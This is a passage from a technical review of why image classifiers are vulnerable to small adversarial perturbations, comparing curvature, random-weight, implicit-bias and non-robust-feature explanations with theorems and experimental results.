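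The experiment also has to include networks with a wide enough range of curvatures. Curvature shortens the distance only when k exceeds the gradient's length divided by F, which is why lowering k from 1 to 0 in the example doesn't change r. Without networks well above that threshold, the experiment could find no effect even if sharper bending does bring the boundary closer.

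## Whether local geometry follows from global properties

A test of curvature alone would show how curvature affects the boundary distance r, but not why a network has the gradients and curvature it does. Global explanations could account for these. For example, high dimension might determine the score F, its gradient and its curvature at an input, which in turn determine r. Local and global explanations would then describe different steps in the same process instead of competing. The strongest evidence that global properties determine r in this way comes from theorems about untrained networks.

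### Networks with random weights

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, consider a network with d inputs, k hidden neurons and a single output,

F(x) = (1/√k) Σ aᵢ ψ(wᵢ·x)

whose sign gives the class. Here ψ is the activation function, each aᵢ is 1 or −1 at random, and each wᵢ is a random vector of length about 1. The input x has length √d, so its entries are typically about 1.

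With high probability, F(x) and the length of its gradient are then both around 1, whatever d is. If ψ is smooth, the largest second derivative of F in any direction is only about 1/√d, apart from logarithmic factors, because each wᵢ typically has about 1/√d of its length along a given direction. Moving a distance of 1 therefore hardly changes the gradient, so F is nearly linear over that distance. One step along the gradient is enough to reverse the sign of F, and the length of this step doesn't grow with d. The step is about 1/√d of the input's length, or 1.8% for a CIFAR-10 image.

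A network of rectified linear units bends only where neurons switch on or off, and a small change to the input switches few of them. The input to a typical neuron, wᵢ·x, is about 1, and changing x by length 1 in a fixed direction moves it by about 1/√d. With d = 3,072 inputs, such a change switches about 0.6% of the neurons and alters the gradient by about a tenth of its length. An attacker can choose the direction after seeing the weights, so the proof has to cover all directions at once, which requires the number of neurons to stay well below exponential in d.

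*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) had proved the first result of this kind, for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Its proof shows, without relying on near-linearity, that too few active neurons can switch off close to the input to make the gradient very short, so a path that keeps following the gradient eventually reverses the sign. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to any fixed number of layers. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width by proving only that F is nearly linear along the gradient, the one direction that the attack uses. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely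 and Mehalel, 2026) has since covered convolutional networks with smooth activations.

In a network of rectified linear units without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, and F(x) equals ∇F(x)·x. The distance to the boundary that the gradient predicts, |F|/‖∇F‖, is therefore the input's length times the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the input and the gradient. If the weights are random, the gradient's direction is random relative to the input, and this absolute value averages about 0.8/√d. The predicted change is then 2.9% of the input's length for MNIST and 0.2% for ImageNet. DeepFool reports averages for trained networks of 11% and 20% on MNIST, and 0.19% and 0.27% on ImageNet. The relative change is smaller on ImageNet, as predicted. The close match there is partly a coincidence, because in a random network the nearest of a thousand rival classes would be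 several times closer than the single rival in this calculation.

In these networks, global properties determine the local geometry through the gradient. The number of inputs and the independence of the weights fix the slope of F relative to its score, and this ratio fixes r. Curvature has almost no effect on r. If F and the length of its gradient are both 1 and the curvature is 1/√3,072, the quadratic formula gives r = 0.99, compared with 1 for a flat boundary. The sharp bends that researchers have measured in some directions probably come from training.

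### From random to trained networks

The theorems apply to very large networks. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues assumes that the narrowest layer, counting the input, has at least (Cℓ log D)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, D is the size of the widest layer and C is a constant. Even with C = 1 and a single hidden layer as wide as the input, the input would need more than 10⁷⁰⁰ dimensions. Experiments suggest that much smaller networks behave the same way. Bubeck and colleagues tested 100 random networks of each size, each on 100 inputs. With one hidden layer and more than 50 input dimensions and neurons, a step along the gradient reversed the sign of the output every time. Deeper networks, with up to six hidden layers, needed more input dimensions and neurons to produce the same result.

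Bartlett and colleagues also prove that if the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d, a random network's output is nearly constant, so no small change to the input can reverse its sign. High dimension alone therefore does not guarantee adversarial examples, even in a random network.

Training is a bigger obstacle to applying the theorems, because it makes the weights depend on the data and on one another. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. In the CURE experiments, one gradient step fooled an ordinary ResNet-18 far less often than 20 smaller steps within the same bound, so the gradient at the image was often a poor guide to the boundary. This suggests that trained networks stay nearly linear only in part. Daniely and Schacham trained small networks of two to eight layers to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, with each image scaled to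 a length of 28. Most adversarial examples were a few units from the original image, while the random-weight calculation gives an average of 0.8. Training seems to have moved the boundary away from the images, though not far.

The theorems do avoid one weakness of concentration-of-measure arguments, which require evenly spread data and then apply to every classifier. Daniely and Schacham's result holds for any distribution of inputs, including those for which some other classifier would be robust. They consider these the interesting cases, since people can do the same tasks without being fooled. Montanari and Wu note that concentration explains why errors are nearby but not why a single gradient step finds them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues left open whether data geometry or architecture makes larger images easier to attack, and these results show that architecture and random weights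 can be enough to cause the effect.

### Training can prefer the fragile network

Suppose a training set has m = 1,000 images, half in each class, with d = 3,072 inputs per image. The images are perpendicular to one another, and each has length √d, about 55. A network can separate the classes by giving each image its own neuron, with a negative bias that keeps the neuron off for the other images. No change shorter than √d/2, about 28, can then alter the network's answer for any training image.

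A second network has two neurons, one for each class, with weights proportional to the sum of that class's images. It gives every training image the same score as the first network does. But a change of length √(d/m), about 1.8, can move any of these images to the boundary, because the change can combine the directions of all 1,000 images.

Training favours solutions like the second. Earlier theorems had shown that gradient descent with the usual loss and infinitely small steps moves toward networks that satisfy the first-order conditions for minimising the size of the weights while giving every training example a score of at least 1. The smallest possible value of half the sum of the squared weights and biases is about 1,000 for the first network and 0.8 for the second.

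Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove that every two-layer network satisfying those conditions is fragile on such data. Adding or subtracting a single vector, depending on the class, flips the network's prediction on every training example. The vector is proportional to the sum of one class's images minus the sum of the other's, and its length is of order √(d/m). Since it depends only on the training data, the same vector works on every two-layer network that training could converge to, whatever the width or starting weights.

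This is surprising because, in a linear classifier, the smallest weights that achieve a given score also give the largest l2 distance. That no longer holds when the network has a hidden layer. The fragile network also behaves much like a linear classifier, while the robust network's boundary has to bend around each image separately, so flattening it would make the network worse.

The theorem covers only training examples and requires fewer examples (m) than input dimensions (d). Even when the images are perpendicular, m can be at most about d/3, a limit that the example above just meets. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues found that the same vector still flipped almost all the examples when the dataset was much larger than d.

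*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the proof to new inputs and larger training sets. The data form k clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and each cluster has a single label. The trained network classifies new examples almost perfectly, yet one perturbation vector with a length of order √(d/k) makes it misclassify nearly all of them. For the same data, there is a network that withstands perturbations of length up to √d/8. If the clusters are tight, a nearest-neighbour classifier is robust too, so the data alone don't cause the fragility. Bubeck and Sellke proved that a smooth fit to noisy labels needs many parameters, but here training does not find the robust solution however wide the network is.

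The gap between the two networks appears only when the number of clusters, k, is large. With d = 3,072 inputs, the theorem's conditions allow at most nine clusters, even if the centres are perpendicular and a typical point is only about 1 from its centre. With nine clusters, √(d/k) is about 18, which is larger than the change of √d/8, about 7, that the robust network is guaranteed to withstand. The theorem therefore does not cover the tiny changes that fool CIFAR-10 networks, though the mechanism may still operate in them.

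*Feature Averaging* (2024) describes the mechanism at the level of individual neurons. It proves that, for data in perpendicular clusters, gradient descent makes each hidden neuron's weights an average of cluster centres, although the network could have learned to distinguish the clusters. It also suggests that more detailed supervision can improve robustness. If averaging causes the vulnerability, labelling the clusters separately should help, because the network could no longer treat all the clusters in a class alike.

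### Brittle features in the data

Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the data instead. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse which class it indicates.

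This can produce a small r, as in an example with two independent, normally distributed features. In the class y = 1, the first feature has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. In the other class, the averages are −1 and −0.1, with the same standard deviations. A classifier that uses only the first feature is 84% accurate, and r is 1 for an average input. The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its average divided by its variance, so the weights are 1 and 40. This classifier is 98.7% accurate, but r falls to 0.125.

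The boundary is flat and tilts as in Tanay and Griffin's account, but here the tilt improves accuracy on new data and isn't due to overfitting. A global property also determines a local one in this case, because the variances of the data determine the weights, and the weights determine the slope.

Ilyas and colleagues were looking for non-robust features in photographs when they ran the relabelling experiment that the dimpled manifold model tries to explain. They chose the target classes for their adversarial examples in two ways, and the second network's accuracy on ordinary test images depended on which way they used.

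| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing because the targets follow a fixed rule. If every picture of a dog is labeled "cat", a network that learned what people see would call every dog in the test set a cat. The trained network's correct answers must therefore come from patterns that the attack added.

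In another experiment, the team built a training set intended to contain only robust features. They altered an unrelated image until it produced the same response in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network as a chosen training image did. Ordinary training on the altered images gave a network with good robust accuracy, but almost none when the images were made with an ordinary network instead. Because the successful set was made using an adversarially trained network, the new network's robustness may have come from that network. The experiment shows that changing the data can be enough for ordinary training to produce a robust network, but not that the original data forced the ordinary network to be fragile.

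Non-robust features directly explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks trained on the same data can learn the same predictive pattern, which is a reason to expect them to fail in the same direction. Curvature in one network at one input gives no reason to expect this. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images altered to fool a ResNet-50 and relabelled with the fixed rule. The architectures that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

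### Objections to non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues report two early challenges. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer, and a network trained on them failed to learn the task. Some adversarial examples therefore don't depend on useful features. Gabriel Goh found that traces of robust features leak into the training set with random targets and provide a little accuracy. Leakage can't explain the results for fixed targets, where robust features indicate the wrong class.

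More recently, Salvatore and colleagues found that the whole set of images confidently assigned to a class has a lower measured dimension in robust networks, and they object that non-robust features alone would not explain this. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because the measurement depends on how hard it is to alter noise until the network confidently assigns it to the class, and removing non-robust features would make this harder too. Gorton and Lewis instead propose overlapping features as the main cause of adversarial examples.

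A more basic problem is that successful relabelling shows that networks use brittle, predictive directions, but not that accuracy requires them. In the clustered data of Frei and colleagues, the direction of the universal perturbation classifies nearly all inputs correctly by itself, and a relatively small change to an input can reverse that classification, so the direction counts as a non-robust feature. Relabelling should work on these data too, because a second network could learn the same direction from the altered inputs. Yet an equally accurate, robust classifier exists. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe data on which ordinary training produces a fragile classifier although a perfectly accurate and robust one is available.

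The two accounts differ mainly over whether such an alternative exists for photographs. If accuracy depends on brittle features, making a network robust must reduce its accuracy, but if training overlooks a robust solution, a better method could avoid that loss. Adversarial training lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy on unperturbed images in the CURE experiments, which fits the first possibility better. But too little data or an imperfect training method could have the same effect, and human vision suggests that a more robust solution exists.

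### The explanations compared

In the following table, a fact is "derived" if it follows from an explanation's own assumptions, "compatible" if it needs a further assumption, and "unexplained" if the explanation gives no reason to expect it. The last column covers why adversarial training helps.

| Explanation | Small size | Transfer | Universal perturbations | Noise tolerance | Adversarial training |
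|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary curvature | compatible | unexplained | derived | derived | compatible |
| Concentration of measure | derived | unexplained | unexplained | compatible | unexplained |
| Random weights | derived | unexplained | derived | derived | unexplained |
| Training's preference for small weights | derived | derived | derived | derived | compatible |
| Non-robust features | compatible | derived | compatible | compatible | derived |

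Random weights explain noise tolerance well. By the √d rule for linear classifiers, noise must have about the same norm as the image before it changes the classification. But random weights, like leftover initial weights, can't explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Bubeck and colleagues also say that no theory yet explains why adversarial training with several gradient steps works.

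The preference for small weights does best in the table, but all of its "derived" entries come from two-layer networks and very simple data. Adversarial training could still help under these theorems, since a robust network exists, but the theorems don't prove that adversarial training would find one.

The evidence for non-robust features comes from real photographs, but the explanation assumes that small changes can reverse these features, so it doesn't derive how small those changes are. The explanation does predict the effect of adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed classes, adversarial training makes the classifier behave as if the features were noisier than they are. This mostly reduces the weight on features with little variance, such as the second feature in the example above.

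### Experiments that change one cause at a time

In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues tested several proposed causes separately, mostly using fast gradient sign method attacks. They used weight decay to make networks less linear and found no clear effect on accuracy under attack. This is a poor test of linearity, because weight decay shrinks the weights, and a linear classifier with smaller weights is just as linear. They also replaced the usual output layer, whose class probabilities must add up to 1, with one that scores each class independently. With the new layer, accuracy fell more slowly under weak attacks but ended lower under strong ones.

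Two of their changes to the data had clearer effects. In one, Li and colleagues trained ten shallow networks on CIFAR-10 and removed the training images that all ten got wrong before training a deeper network. The deeper network became more robust and lost a little ordinary accuracy. They had expected this because a network that keeps each class in one connected region may need narrow bridges to reach unusual examples. However, they didn't observe any bridges, and they call their evidence indirect.

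They also trained MNIST networks on two to ten digit classes. Robustness fell as they added classes, even with the total number of training images fixed at 10,000. This result is consistent with every explanation, since each added class brings another boundary that may lie closer to an input than the existing ones.

Three sets of experiments tested individual steps in the chain more directly. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that enlarging the images steepened the gradient and made networks more fragile. Melamed and colleagues found that smaller initial weights moved the boundary farther from the data. In experiments by Srinivas and colleagues, penalising the gradient improved robustness far more than lowering normalised curvature.

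Together, these results support the view that in trained networks too, global properties affect the gradient, which in turn affects the distance to the boundary. None of the three teams measured how the boundary's curvature changed as they varied the global property, so the origin of its sharpest bends remains unknown.
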